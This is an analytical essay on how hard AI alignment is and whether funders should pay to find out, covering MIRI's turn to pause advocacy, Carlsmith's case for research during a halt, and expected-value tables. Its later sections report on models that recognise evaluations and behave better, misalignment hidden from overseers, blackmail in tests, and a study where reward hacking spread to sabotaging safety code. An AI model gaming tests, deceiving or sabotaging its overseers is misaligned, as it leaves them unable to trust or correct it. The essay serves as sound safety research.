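Something like an alarm went off in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and that Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported that public attention to AI risk then surged and that chief executives of leading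 AI companies called for a slowdown. But only evidence that no plan can work would show that alignment is hard in Anthropic's sense, and the lack of a plan so far is not such evidence.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has changed direction twice because of what it came to believe about alignment. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, which is a strong form of alignment by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment problem.

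The second change took longer. In 2017 MIRI began an engineering-heavy push on alignment, and in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". MIRI started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and began moving to public communication and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). It announced the new strategy in January 2024. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communication would serve that aim, and research would continue at a lower priority.

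MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. The hope came from events in 2023. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's site for a week. The heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

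A belief about difficulty therefore can't fully explain MIRI's turn to policy. Yudkowsky already called the situation "incredibly grim" in late 2021, before that turn. MIRI says that until recently it had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, even though technical progress had been slight. In terms of the three-world example, both the probability of a hard world and the value of pause advocacy in that world went up.

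The belief that nobody will solve alignment in time was still necessary for some of the people involved. In the discussion under the announcement, a commenter explaining MIRI's reasoning called it a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their view on a larger one. Without it, this commenter would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Another commenter doubted the belief, arguing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all wrongly assumed it existed, and who progressed quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption.

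MIRI has since carried out much of its new plan. It hired a communications team and a technical governance team. The governance team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), concludes that every path it considers carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, except one in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then use them. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller, and MIRI released a draft treaty with it. MIRI (2025) reports that its chief executive was invited to testify to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and that members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research. In January 2026 a congressman held the book up in Congress, according to a retrospective by Yudkowsky, So8res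 and Sabien (2026) posted a year after the book came out. That year MIRI also started a news channel called AI StopWatch and compiled a memo, updated in October, of Chinese statements that signal a willingness to negotiate about AI.

It is unclear whether any of this has lowered the risk. MIRI itself wrote in 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's impact and that world leaders were far from coordinating a response.

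### Worlds where effort makes a difference

Some people think that learning how hard alignment is should change plans very little. They ask which worlds are "affectable", meaning that human choices make a large difference to the outcome. In an easy world, extra work on alignment is mostly wasted because things go well anyway. In a hard world, only sweeping restrictions would help, and these face enormous problems of coordination and enforcement. In between, special effort is both necessary and likely to succeed. On this view, the value of an intervention is the sum, over the worlds, of:

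P(world) × value of the intervention in that world × tractability of the intervention

Someone could think the intermediate worlds have a probability well below one half and still find that those worlds make up most of the sum. That person would then fund technical research and achievable regulation without needing to settle the exact probabilities.

If this argument is right, the value of information falls. Suppose every payoff in the hard world of the three-world example is divided by four, so that research removes 0.25 points of risk there, governance 1 and pause advocacy 2. At the original probabilities, research is the best choice without information, with an expected payoff of 5.35. Perfect information raises this to 6.0, so it is worth 0.65 points instead of 1.7. The test that flags 70% of hard worlds and 10% of the others is worth nothing, because research remains the best choice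 even after a flag.

The argument is supposed to hold whatever the exact probabilities are, so it should still hold if a hard world is more likely. The next table splits the remaining probability between easy and intermediate worlds in the usual 3-to-5 ratio.

| Probability of a hard world | Best use, original payoffs | Best use, reduced payoffs | Perfect information, original | Perfect information, reduced | Test, original | Test, reduced |
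|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Research | Research | 1.70 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Research | Research | 3.03 | 0.93 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | Pause advocacy | Research | 2.10 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | Pause advocacy | Pause advocacy | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.46 |

The affectable-worlds argument is right about which plan to choose over a wide range of probabilities. With the reduced payoffs, the funder keeps funding research until the probability of a hard world reaches about 0.74, compared with 0.41 before. But information can still be valuable within that range. At 0.6, the test is worth slightly more than it was with the original payoffs, because the funder is now closer to the point where they would switch plans. The argument is therefore a good reason not to pay for evidence if you think a hard world is fairly unlikely, but a poor one if you think it is more likely than not.

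The argument also depends on whether governments would agree to a halt. If the probability of a hard world is 0.5, the funder should choose pause advocacy under the original payoffs and research under the reduced ones. These cases differ only in how much anyone can achieve in a hard world, which is one of the things MIRI changed its mind about in 2023. Finding out whether governments would agree could therefore be worth as much to the funder as finding out how hard alignment is. Also, if most people crowd into work on the intermediate worlds, they neglect the cheapest ways to help in a hard one, and the next dollar spent on those does more good than you would expect from the average.

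Someone who accepts the whole argument still has things to learn, because "intermediate" covers many different situations. Modest liability might be enough to make developers careful, or it might take comprehensive regulation. The problem might be Anthropic's medium-easy kind or its medium-hard kind. Evidence on these points would change how people divide money within research and governance, even if it never led them to shift any to pause advocacy.

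### Whether a hard problem rules out research

In the three-world example, research has almost no value in a hard world, and some pause advocates agree. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, disagrees in a 2026 essay. He thinks alignment may well be hard, and that if it is, humanity would probably need to slow AI development to survive. He supports serious effort to make a slowdown possible. But he thinks that giving up technical work and putting nearly everything into restraint would be a mistake, even for people who expect alignment to be difficult.

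Carlsmith's main reason is that a halt would probably not last. Governments can monitor large data centres, but will find it much harder to monitor research on better algorithms, which steadily reduces the computing power an AI system needs. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a halt, since fewer people would be working with less equipment, or speed up if AI systems did the research. He concludes that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of maintaining a pause for at least a few years, but that maintaining one for decades would be much harder.

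If a halt lasts only a few years, its benefit depends on what people do with the time. Carlsmith proposes using it for alignment research, and above all for making AI systems safe enough to do that research themselves, because human researchers are scarce and slow. So restraint and alignment research are each worth more when people also invest in the other.

Carlsmith also considers the risks people face while they wait for safe superintelligence. These include ordinary death, at about 0.75% a year, and other existential threats such as engineered pandemics, which he estimates at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove these risks entirely, a year's pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He worries more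 that enforcing a halt could concentrate power in one country or coalition, or let authoritarian states catch up with democracies.

Carlsmith makes one exception, for people who are highly confident that humanity will survive only if it bans advanced AI for several decades. They have more reason to work solely on a ban, though he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that "nothing less" than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent disaster, and that persuading governments was difficult but still the most viable path. MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, disagree with Carlsmith about how to use the time a halt would provide. They think that people at their current level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment. They want humanity to use the time to enhance human intelligence, for example by running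 a copy of a human brain on a computer, and the enhanced people would then work on alignment. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot.

Carlsmith objects that the enhancement plan would probably take more than a decade, since it means changing biological brains and then waiting for the enhanced people to do the research. Emulating brains on computers might be faster with help from AI, but he thinks it would still take longer than building capable AI researchers. If so, the enhancement plan needs the long halt that he considers unlikely.

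Learning that alignment is hard would not settle this dispute, because both sides already take that possibility seriously. The dispute depends more on how long a halt could last and whether today's researchers could use the time. A five-year halt would suit Carlsmith's plan but be too short for the enhancement plan, while a fifty-year halt would be long enough for both. A funder who agrees with Carlsmith would respond to bad news about alignment by moving some money from research to restraint. They would gain less from the news than the funder in the three-world example, who moves the entire budget.

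### Who can act on the answer

The formulas assume that the funder can switch freely once the evidence is in. In practice, switching sacrifices some risk reduction because of lost time, retraining or broken commitments. The table below shows how the original three-world example changes if any move away from research lowers risk reduction by a fixed number of percentage points.

| Cost of switching | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
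|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

As switching becomes harder, the test is the first to lose its value. Switching after a flag raises the funder's payoff by only 2.7 points on average, because the flag may be a false alarm. If the switch itself lost the funder more than that, the funder would ignore the flag. A test is therefore worth running for people who would lose a lot by changing course only if it can give them stronger evidence.

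A researcher with specialised skills is often in this position. Suppose an interpretability researcher would be half as good at pause advocacy as someone trained for it. After a flag, their advocacy is worth 2.9 points and their research 3.05, so they should stay in research, even though they now think a hard world is more likely than not. Commenters on the EA Forum copy of MIRI's announcement asked whether staff hired for technical ability could move into policy work at all. One MIRI staff member dissented for a similar reason. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure compliance. Researchers can move to this kind of work and still use their existing skills.

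A funder can move much faster, because it can redirect its next round of grants within months without retraining anyone. But somebody has to be ready to use the money, and MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training staff for its new teams. An organisation that changes strategy before its funders do also risks losing their support. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it did not know how many of the donors to its alignment research would also fund communication and policy. Its fundraiser in late 2025 aimed for $6 million including matching funds, and raised just over $1.8 million plus all the matching money available, up to another $1.6 million. The shortfall doesn't show that donors disliked the new strategy, since MIRI already had about $10 million in reserve and had not held a fundraiser for six years.

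It is relatively easy for an AI company to move safety staff between projects, but Anthropic's plan for the case where alignment is hard also includes helping to persuade the world not to build more advanced versions of the technology Anthropic sells. Carlsmith describes two things a company can do alone, neither of which would be enough if alignment is hard. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to do safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A company can also drop out of the race and share its safety research, but its rivals could carry on.

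Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that governments can do what hard worlds require inside their own borders, because states already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, and already ban some kinds of research. Agreements between rival states are much harder. Before approving the next step in a country's AI development, international inspectors might need to see its most valuable technical secrets, and the country would expect those secrets to reach its rivals. So governments have the most influence over the outcome in a hard world, but they would find it slowest and hardest to change course. Funders are among those who can change course most easily, but their influence is limited. A finding would therefore be most valuable if it reached governments and they acted on it, but whether they would is also the least certain.

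A change of strategy can be harder to reverse than to make. One commenter on MIRI's announcement worried about what would happen if MIRI based its message on alignment being very hard and the next few years brought progress, or something most people couldn't distinguish from progress. MIRI might then lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another commenter predicted that the change would have little effect on politics but would discourage people from doing technical research. Those people would be hard to bring back if alignment turned out to be tractable.

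People can avoid some of these losses by choosing work that is useful however hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic describes its research as a portfolio of this kind. It wants better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of telling how safe a system is. If alignment is easy, good safety tests would show that systems are safe. If it is moderately hard, they would help keep the risk low, and if it is very hard, they would convince other people of the danger.

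Suppose the funder in the three-world example can also pay for such work, and that it removes 2 points of risk in an easy world, 8 in an intermediate one and 6 in a hard one. The work's expected payoff is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.8, compared with 5.5 for ordinary research. Perfect information is now worth 1.4 points instead of 1.7, and the test is worth 0.33 instead of 0.59. The funder has less reason to pay for evidence because the default choice no longer does so badly in a hard world.

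Adding this work as an option changes the value of the information only if the work is the best choice at least some of the time. If it removed 2, 5 and 4 points, its expected payoff would be 3.9. The funder would not choose it before the test or after either result, so the information would be worth as much as it was without that option.

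## The case for and against putting this question first

A funder has less need to know how hard alignment is if it can pay for work that helps either way. Some people still think that finding out should come before most other safety work. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of this case in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2022). He thought funders lacked well-argued answers more than they lacked money or connections. If they had good arguments that alignment would be very hard, they could spend heavily on persuading people to coordinate, and if the arguments showed otherwise, they could spend just as heavily on speeding up the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely. These two efforts would partly undo each other, so a funder who doesn't know which one to support might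 sensibly support neither.

In 2023 another writer argued that working out how hard alignment is may be among the most important research directions there are. The argument has five premises:

- People are very uncertain about how hard alignment is, and much of this uncertainty is hard to express as probabilities.
- Reducing the uncertainty may be much easier than solving alignment, even if alignment is hard.
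- The research that would reduce it differs from most existing research.
- The answer would change what people should do.
- If alignment is hard and time is short, nobody will solve it in time, so the priority is to discover that it is hard and convince everyone else.

The writer was about 60% confident that these claims were largely correct.

### Uncertainty without odds

People clearly disagree about how hard alignment is. The writer's main evidence was that implied estimates of the alignment tax ran from about 1 to 2 or more. A year later, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up to Martin's ten-level scale, still found no consensus. The writer thought this was because researchers reason from different models of the problem, with little direct evidence for any of them. Yudkowsky, for example, expects that good behaviour learned in training won't carry over reliably to unfamiliar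 situations, and that progress comes in jumps. He relies heavily on the example of natural selection for both. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from situations where nobody knows the odds.

Some people have become less uncertain since then. Transformer reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. But informed people still disagree, and even optimists think the main test is still to come. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce.

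A better objection is that Knightian uncertainty makes the argument's conclusion harder to support. The value of learning how hard alignment is depends on how likely each level of difficulty is. Without defensible probabilities, nobody can show that learning the answer is worth more than working on alignment. The usual response is to make rough estimates. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) points out that people choose between projects anyway, so they already make implicit judgements about when work on such problems is worthwhile.

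A rough estimate of alignment's difficulty can be enough to guide funding. Suppose you think alignment will take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and you consider each tenfold step within that range equally likely. Raising the total from 10,000 researcher-years to 20,000 then has about a 10% chance of being what solves the problem. A funder can decide whether that is worth the money without narrowing the range. So great uncertainty is a reason to study difficulty first only if the uncertainty can be reduced at a reasonable cost.

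### Whether a hard problem is easy to recognise

The writer expects only a weak correlation between how hard alignment is and how hard it is to tell that it is hard. In mathematics, the difficulty of a hard problem can be easy or hard to recognize. Alan Turing proved in a single paper in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Fermat's last theorem looks like something a good student might settle, but it took more than 350 years to prove.

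The writer accepts that testing a particular alignment method would probably not reveal much, since a model trained on human ratings might behave well until it is about as capable as its judges. The writer proposes studying the causes of failure instead, such as goals that don't carry over to new situations, sudden jumps in ability and deception, which might all appear in much weaker systems. Researchers would make the pessimists' intuitions precise enough to predict something about such a system, then test the prediction. The writer also expects this to be easier if alignment is extremely hard, because there would be stronger theorems to prove or clearer failures to demonstrate. However, earlier attempts to find predictions that optimists and pessimists disagreed on had not been very successful.

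What makes alignment hard may also hide how hard it is. People will catch a model that deceives them clumsily and can try to correct it, but if it deceives them well, they won't know there is anything to correct.

Hubinger's account of the evidence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports this objection. The misaligned models researchers had found by late 2025 were easy to identify. Their visible reasoning included their bad intentions, and invented scenarios were enough to elicit misaligned behavior. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide misalignment better.

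At the start of 2024, he had estimated how likely each of three sources of misalignment was to be catastrophic. He put the chance at 5–10% for models that become misaligned just from learning to predict text, 10–15% for further training that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 20–25% for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because such training rewards gathering resources and power. Nearly two years later he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%. But he thought researchers had encountered only the easy version of the second problem and had barely encountered the third, so they had learned less about the two dangers that worried him more.

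In the three-world example, the test flags 70% of hard worlds and 10% of the others. Suppose that in half of the hard worlds, by probability, nothing goes visibly wrong in weaker systems, so the test flags only 10% of those. It then flags 40% of hard worlds overall, and its value falls from 0.59 points to 0.17. If such worlds make up more than about 70% of the hard worlds, the test is worth nothing, because a flag is no longer strong enough evidence to change the funder's plan.

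Designing a suitable experiment is also hard. Karnofsky was bothered that he couldn't easily describe even a hypothetical result that would substantially shift his view of how hard alignment is. As a deliberately naive starting point, he suggested training a model to satisfy people who rate its answers quickly, then asking other people to rate the answers with more time and care. If the careful raters also approved, that would be some evidence that the model hadn't just learned to trick the hurried ones, though a model that could fool the careful raters would also pass.

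Christiano pointed out a different problem in 2016. It is very hard to be right that a problem can't be solved, because someone would have to rule out every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. The same difficulty applies to claiming that nobody can break into a computer system. He did expect that if alignment were infeasible, people who worked on it would come to understand much better why. For many decisions it would be enough to know that no method will be ready within ten years, but that claim also depends on ideas people haven't had yet.

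Hubinger's objection doesn't rule out the writer's proposal, and he favours something close to it. He thinks researchers can probably now study the long-task problem before it appears in practice, using model organisms, which are models made misaligned on purpose. Because researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can see whether their tests find it. Such experiments would show that a failure is possible and what it looks like, but not how often ordinary training causes it. The premise is therefore plausible for failures that people can reproduce in weaker systems and much less so for failures that depend on a model being more capable than its overseers, and nobody yet knows which kind matters more.

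### Whether it takes a different kind of research

In 2022 Karnofsky knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce work that would substantially change readers' minds about how hard alignment is. The 2023 writer agreed that most researchers were asking how to align AI, and were learning about its difficulty only incidentally. Research aimed at the difficulty itself would instead involve turning rival intuitions into conflicting predictions, or trying to build specific failures, such as a "gradient hacker", a model that manipulates its own training.

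Studying the difficulty of alignment first may be unnecessary, because researchers can learn how hard a problem is by trying to solve it. As one commenter described it, they would solve the easy parts, move on to harder ones, and judge the remaining difficulty by their rate of progress. The commenter acknowledged that this might fail if researchers only thought they had solved the earlier problems, or if a single missing piece blocked everything that came later. The writer agreed, and added that the hard problems seem to have little to do with easier ones such as making a language model say nice things.

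The distinction between the two kinds of research was clearer in 2023 than it is now. Building failures on purpose has since become a normal part of alignment research, and many of the early demonstrations of misalignment came from it, according to Transformer. The work is easier to fund now that the field exists, but the next grant probably matters less than it would have when almost nobody was doing it.

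### Christiano's bound

The answer clearly affects some people's plans. Transformer also reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. The 2023 writer considered larger changes. Given the other existential risks of the coming century, there would be a strong case for continuing to build AGI if everyone knew that alignment was easy. If everyone instead knew that it was intractable for the next fifty years, campaigners could drop policies that merely delay AGI and aim only for a long halt.

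Christiano's 2016 essay offers a way to limit how much knowing the difficulty of alignment could be worth. He argued that people should start work on alignment without waiting to learn the technical details of future AI systems. Even if each possible set of details called for a completely different approach, he wrote, knowing the details in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the likeliest set. The same reasoning applies to knowing how hard alignment is.

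Call the probability of each case p(i), and suppose a unit of effort achieves 1 if it goes to the approach that suits the actual case and 0 otherwise. Someone who doesn't know the case should bet on the likeliest one and can expect to achieve max p(i). Someone who does know it achieves 1. So:

gain from knowing = 1 ÷ max p(i)

If the most likely case has a probability of 0.5, knowing the answer at most doubles the expected effect. The gain is usually smaller because an approach chosen for one case does some good in others, so someone who doesn't know the answer can guess wrong and still have some effect.

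A commenter asked whether the formula should use the least likely case. Suppose researchers divide their effort among the approaches in proportion to the probability of each case. If they learn that a case with a probability of 0.2 is the real one, they can increase the share of effort they give the right approach from a fifth to all of it, a fivefold gain. The gain is greatest when the least likely case is real.

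Christiano replied that he was thinking of the first unit of effort, which would go to the most likely possibility. Not knowing which possibility is true multiplies the expected effect of that effort by exactly the probability of the most likely one, although someone unlucky might achieve far less than if they had known. The commenter accepted this for one person but thought a group would still work on several approaches.

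Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The commenter's fivefold gain applies to only one case, which has a probability of 0.2. Across all three cases, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the divided effort achieves an average of 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.38, so knowing the answer multiplies it by about 2.6. This is more than Christiano's factor of 2 only because the researchers divided their effort. If every unit of effort does equal good, they would do better to put everything on the most likely case.

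The simple bound also treats every case as equally important. To correct this, let s(i) be what the best approach would achieve in case i, and weight each probability by it:

gain from knowing ≤ [Σ p(i) × s(i)] ÷ [max p(i) × s(i)]

In the three-world example, the best uses of the budget remove 2, 10 and 8 points of risk. Multiplying by each world's probability gives 0.6, 5 and 1.6, which add up to 7.2, so the bound is 7.2 ÷ 5 = 1.44. The actual gain is 7.2 ÷ 5.5 = 1.31, because technical research also does a little good in the easy and hard worlds. Without weighting by the stakes, the bound would have been 2. Weighting lowers it here because the most likely world also has the most at stake. Weighting can also raise the bound. If a hard world had a probability of only 0.1 but nine times as much to gain as the alternative, the unweighted bound would be 1.11 and the weighted one 2.

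*continue working on hard alignment don't give up* recommends using the same weights to choose what to work on. The weight for the case where alignment is hard is the probability of that case multiplied by how much value people could get in it, and the weight for the easy case is calculated the same way. The "affectable worlds" argument in *senses of alignment by default* is another version of this.

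The weighted bound also limits how much of a budget should go to learning how hard alignment is. If payoffs shrink in proportion to the budget that remains, that share can be no higher than the combined weight of every case except the largest, divided by the total weight. In the three-world example, this gives 2.2 ÷ 7.2, or about 31%, and the actual maximum was 24%. A funder with these stakes should therefore never spend most of its budget on the question, though one torn between several cases of similar weight might.

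The bound assumes that the wrong approach is at worst useless, and it can be exceeded if the wrong approach does harm. The 2023 writer thinks that continuing with existing approaches in a hard world would be "suicidal". Suppose technical research added 10 points of risk in the hard world, perhaps by making people too confident. Governance would then be the best choice without information, at 4.4 points, and knowing the answer would multiply this by 1.64, which is above the bound. The case for finding out first therefore gets stronger as the potential harm from the wrong plan increases.

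### Spreading effort instead

A community could also work on several levels of difficulty at once without ever learning which is correct. One proposal is to "saturate" the levels by dividing work according to their probabilities. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it solves itself, then 75% of the research effort should go to the hard version. Some researchers would work on theory for the worst case. Others would work on limiting the harm from a model that is deceptive but not superintelligent, which could help if alignment is only moderately hard. It would be foolish for everyone to neglect an approach that could work because some thought it hopeless and the rest thought it more than the problem required.

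But probabilities alone are a poor guide to dividing effort. Work aimed at a world where alignment needs no deliberate work achieves nothing, so that world's 5% share should go elsewhere. The best way to divide effort among the other cases depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, as in the researcher-years example, dividing effort in proportion to the probabilities is exactly right when the stakes are equal. If value grows with the square root of effort, the best split between the hard and easy versions is about 93% to 7%. If returns don't diminish, everyone should work on the hard version.

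Splitting effort between versions of the problem provides only part of the benefit of knowing which version is right. Suppose a full effort on the right version is worth 100 points, and the payoff grows with the square root of effort. Working only on the hard version is then worth 75 points on average, the best split is worth about 78, and knowing the answer in advance is worth 95. Splitting helps more when people are more uncertain. If two versions are equally likely, working on only one is worth 50 points on average, an even split is worth 71, and knowing the answer is worth 100.

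What is right for a group may not be right for each of its members. The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, discussed this conflict between individual and collective rationality in science. If two rival theories about the structure of DNA have a 70% and a 30% chance of being right, and every scientist works on the likelier one, there is a 30% chance that nobody is working on the right one.

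The solution is for the group to spread out while each person specialises. A researcher who divides a career between two difficult subjects may never become good at either. But once a hundred people are working on one approach, they have probably used up its best opportunities. If the payoff grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the next one would add more than eight times as much by being the first to work on the 30% theory as by being the 101st on the other. An individual who knows where everyone else is working can therefore choose well without learning which theory is right. Skills matter too, because someone who can make progress only on the easier version of alignment should work on that even if the harder version is more likely.

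Pursuing several approaches at once works much better for research than for decisions about whether to build AI. Some people can study oversight while others study worst-case theory, but the world can't both halt frontier development and continue it. A funder can pay for both research and pause advocacy, but governments and companies eventually have to choose whether to halt development.

### Knowing and convincing

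The final premise is that if alignment is hard, then with little time left, the most useful thing anyone can do is find out and tell people. The writer expects that in this case companies will by default train models that only appear aligned. If alignment isn't hard, the writer expects public pressure, visible accidents and worried staff to push companies to do enough safety work. Christiano made a similar point in 2016, when he wrote that AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence of intractability before they seriously considered a different approach, or the coordination that a hard problem would require.

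Finding out how hard alignment is and showing others are separate tasks. A researcher can become certain that alignment is hard after years of failed attempts and still have no evidence to show a minister. Even showing each developer separately might not be enough to get them to stop. The writer thinks this may take common knowledge, meaning that all the developers know alignment is hard and know that the others know. Otherwise, a company that would rather stop might continue because it expects its rivals to.

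A funder can change its own grants on evidence that convinces only itself, but how much good the change does depends on other people. In the three-world example, perfect information lost almost half its value when pause advocacy was half as effective in the hard world. The loss would be the same if the evidence convinced only the funder and pause advocacy did half as much good without governments' support. The premise that discovery comes first depends even more on evidence that convinces others, because the writer sees coordination as the only solution in a hard world.

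*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while it remains unsolved. It argues that making an obscure problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. A commenter doubted that leaders would stop a release even if they understood the problem. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. This shows that an obvious failure doesn't always deter governments, though one contract doesn't show how they would respond to strong evidence of a threat to everyone.

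The writer admits that looking for convincing evidence differs from trying to understand the problem, and it is doubtful that the two go together as closely as the writer expects. Some of the most striking examples of misalignment are tests in which a model resorted to blackmail. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger attributes such over-the-top behaviour to characters that models pick up from fiction about AI, and worries more about characters that would hide their misalignment well. The blackmail is easy to explain to a politician but provides little evidence about the hard version of the problem. A theoretical result about hidden misalignment could matter far more to specialists but persuade almost nobody else.

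## What evidence can tell easy worlds from hard ones

A dramatic case of misalignment can be poor evidence that alignment is hard, because such cases might be just as common if alignment were easy. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is at one level of difficulty than at another. If the ratio is 1, the finding shouldn't change the odds between those two levels.

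Suppose researchers give a new model a demanding safety test, which it would pass with probability 0.9 in an easy world, 0.6 in an intermediate one and 0.3 in a hard one. (These numbers are as invented as the three-world example itself.) A pass is three times as probable in an easy world as in a hard one, so it multiplies the odds of easy against hard by three, from 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 to 4.5. A failure is seven times as probable in a hard world as in an easy one, so it cuts those odds from 1.5 to about 0.2. The probabilities, rounded, are:

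| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Intermediate | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

This test is worth nothing to the funder, because research is still the best use of the budget after either result. The funder's earlier test also had a ratio of 7, but it was worth 0.59 points. That test rarely raised a flag in an easy or intermediate world. In this one, a model would fail 40% of the time in an intermediate world, so a failure is less than twice as probable in a hard world as in an intermediate one. The funder learns from a failure that alignment is probably not easy, but they would need to know whether it is intermediate or hard before changing plans.

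### Hard worlds that look easy

Anthropic warned of hard worlds that look easy until very powerful systems exist. This could happen in several ways. A model may realise that people are testing it and behave as they want, even if it would act differently otherwise. It may have bad goals but not yet be able to act on them. Or the dangerous tendency may appear only in later, more capable models.

The blogger nostalgebraist, discussing Anthropic's tests of Claude 4, adds a possibility that involves no deception. A model may in effect have memorised that it should behave well in the cases the tests cover, and still misbehave in cases nobody tried. There is plenty of evidence for this kind of brittleness, since users can easily get round the training meant to make chatbots harmless.

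If models in a hard world are as likely to pass a test as models in an easy one, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for either world. Suppose models pass with probability 0.9 in easy worlds and 0.3 in hard ones, so that a pass favors easy worlds with a likelihood ratio of 3. If models in half the hard worlds, weighted by probability, instead passed as often as models in easy worlds, the average pass probability across hard worlds would rise to 0.6 and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

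More tests of the same kind hardly help. If the results are independent within each kind of world, two passes have a ratio of 1.8 and three have a ratio of 1.93. The ratio can never exceed 2, because a pass is no evidence against the hard worlds that look easy:

highest possible ratio = 1 ÷ (share of hard worlds that look easy)

Without such worlds, three passes would have had a ratio of 27.

After ten passes, the funder would put the probability of an easy world at about 0.73, an intermediate one at 0.02 and a hard one at 0.24. The probability of a hard world has risen from 0.2 even though every result was good, because the passes are mainly evidence against an intermediate world, where models misbehave often enough for people to notice. The funder should now switch from research to governance, but has no reason to worry less about a hard world.

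There is some direct evidence that models score better when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 0% on one measure of misalignment, but 8% after researchers subtracted from its internal activity a pattern associated with recognising an evaluation. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

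### Recent findings

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to do this. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew it could cheat on. Just as the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on a safety project's code, it tried to sabotage the project about 12% of the time.

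The researchers then tried two remedies. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks in which it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

These results don't clearly favour either world. People should expect some reward hacking in any world, because developers sometimes write bad tests. The spread from cheating to sabotage and the way RLHF hid the problem in chats both seem more probable in a hard world, but a remedy as simple as a change of wording seems more probable in an easy one. Taken together, the results may therefore be about as probable in an easy world as in a hard one. They perhaps fit an intermediate world best, since the problem was serious and researchers found a way to reduce it. The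 researchers had supplied the cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem can arise than of how often it does.

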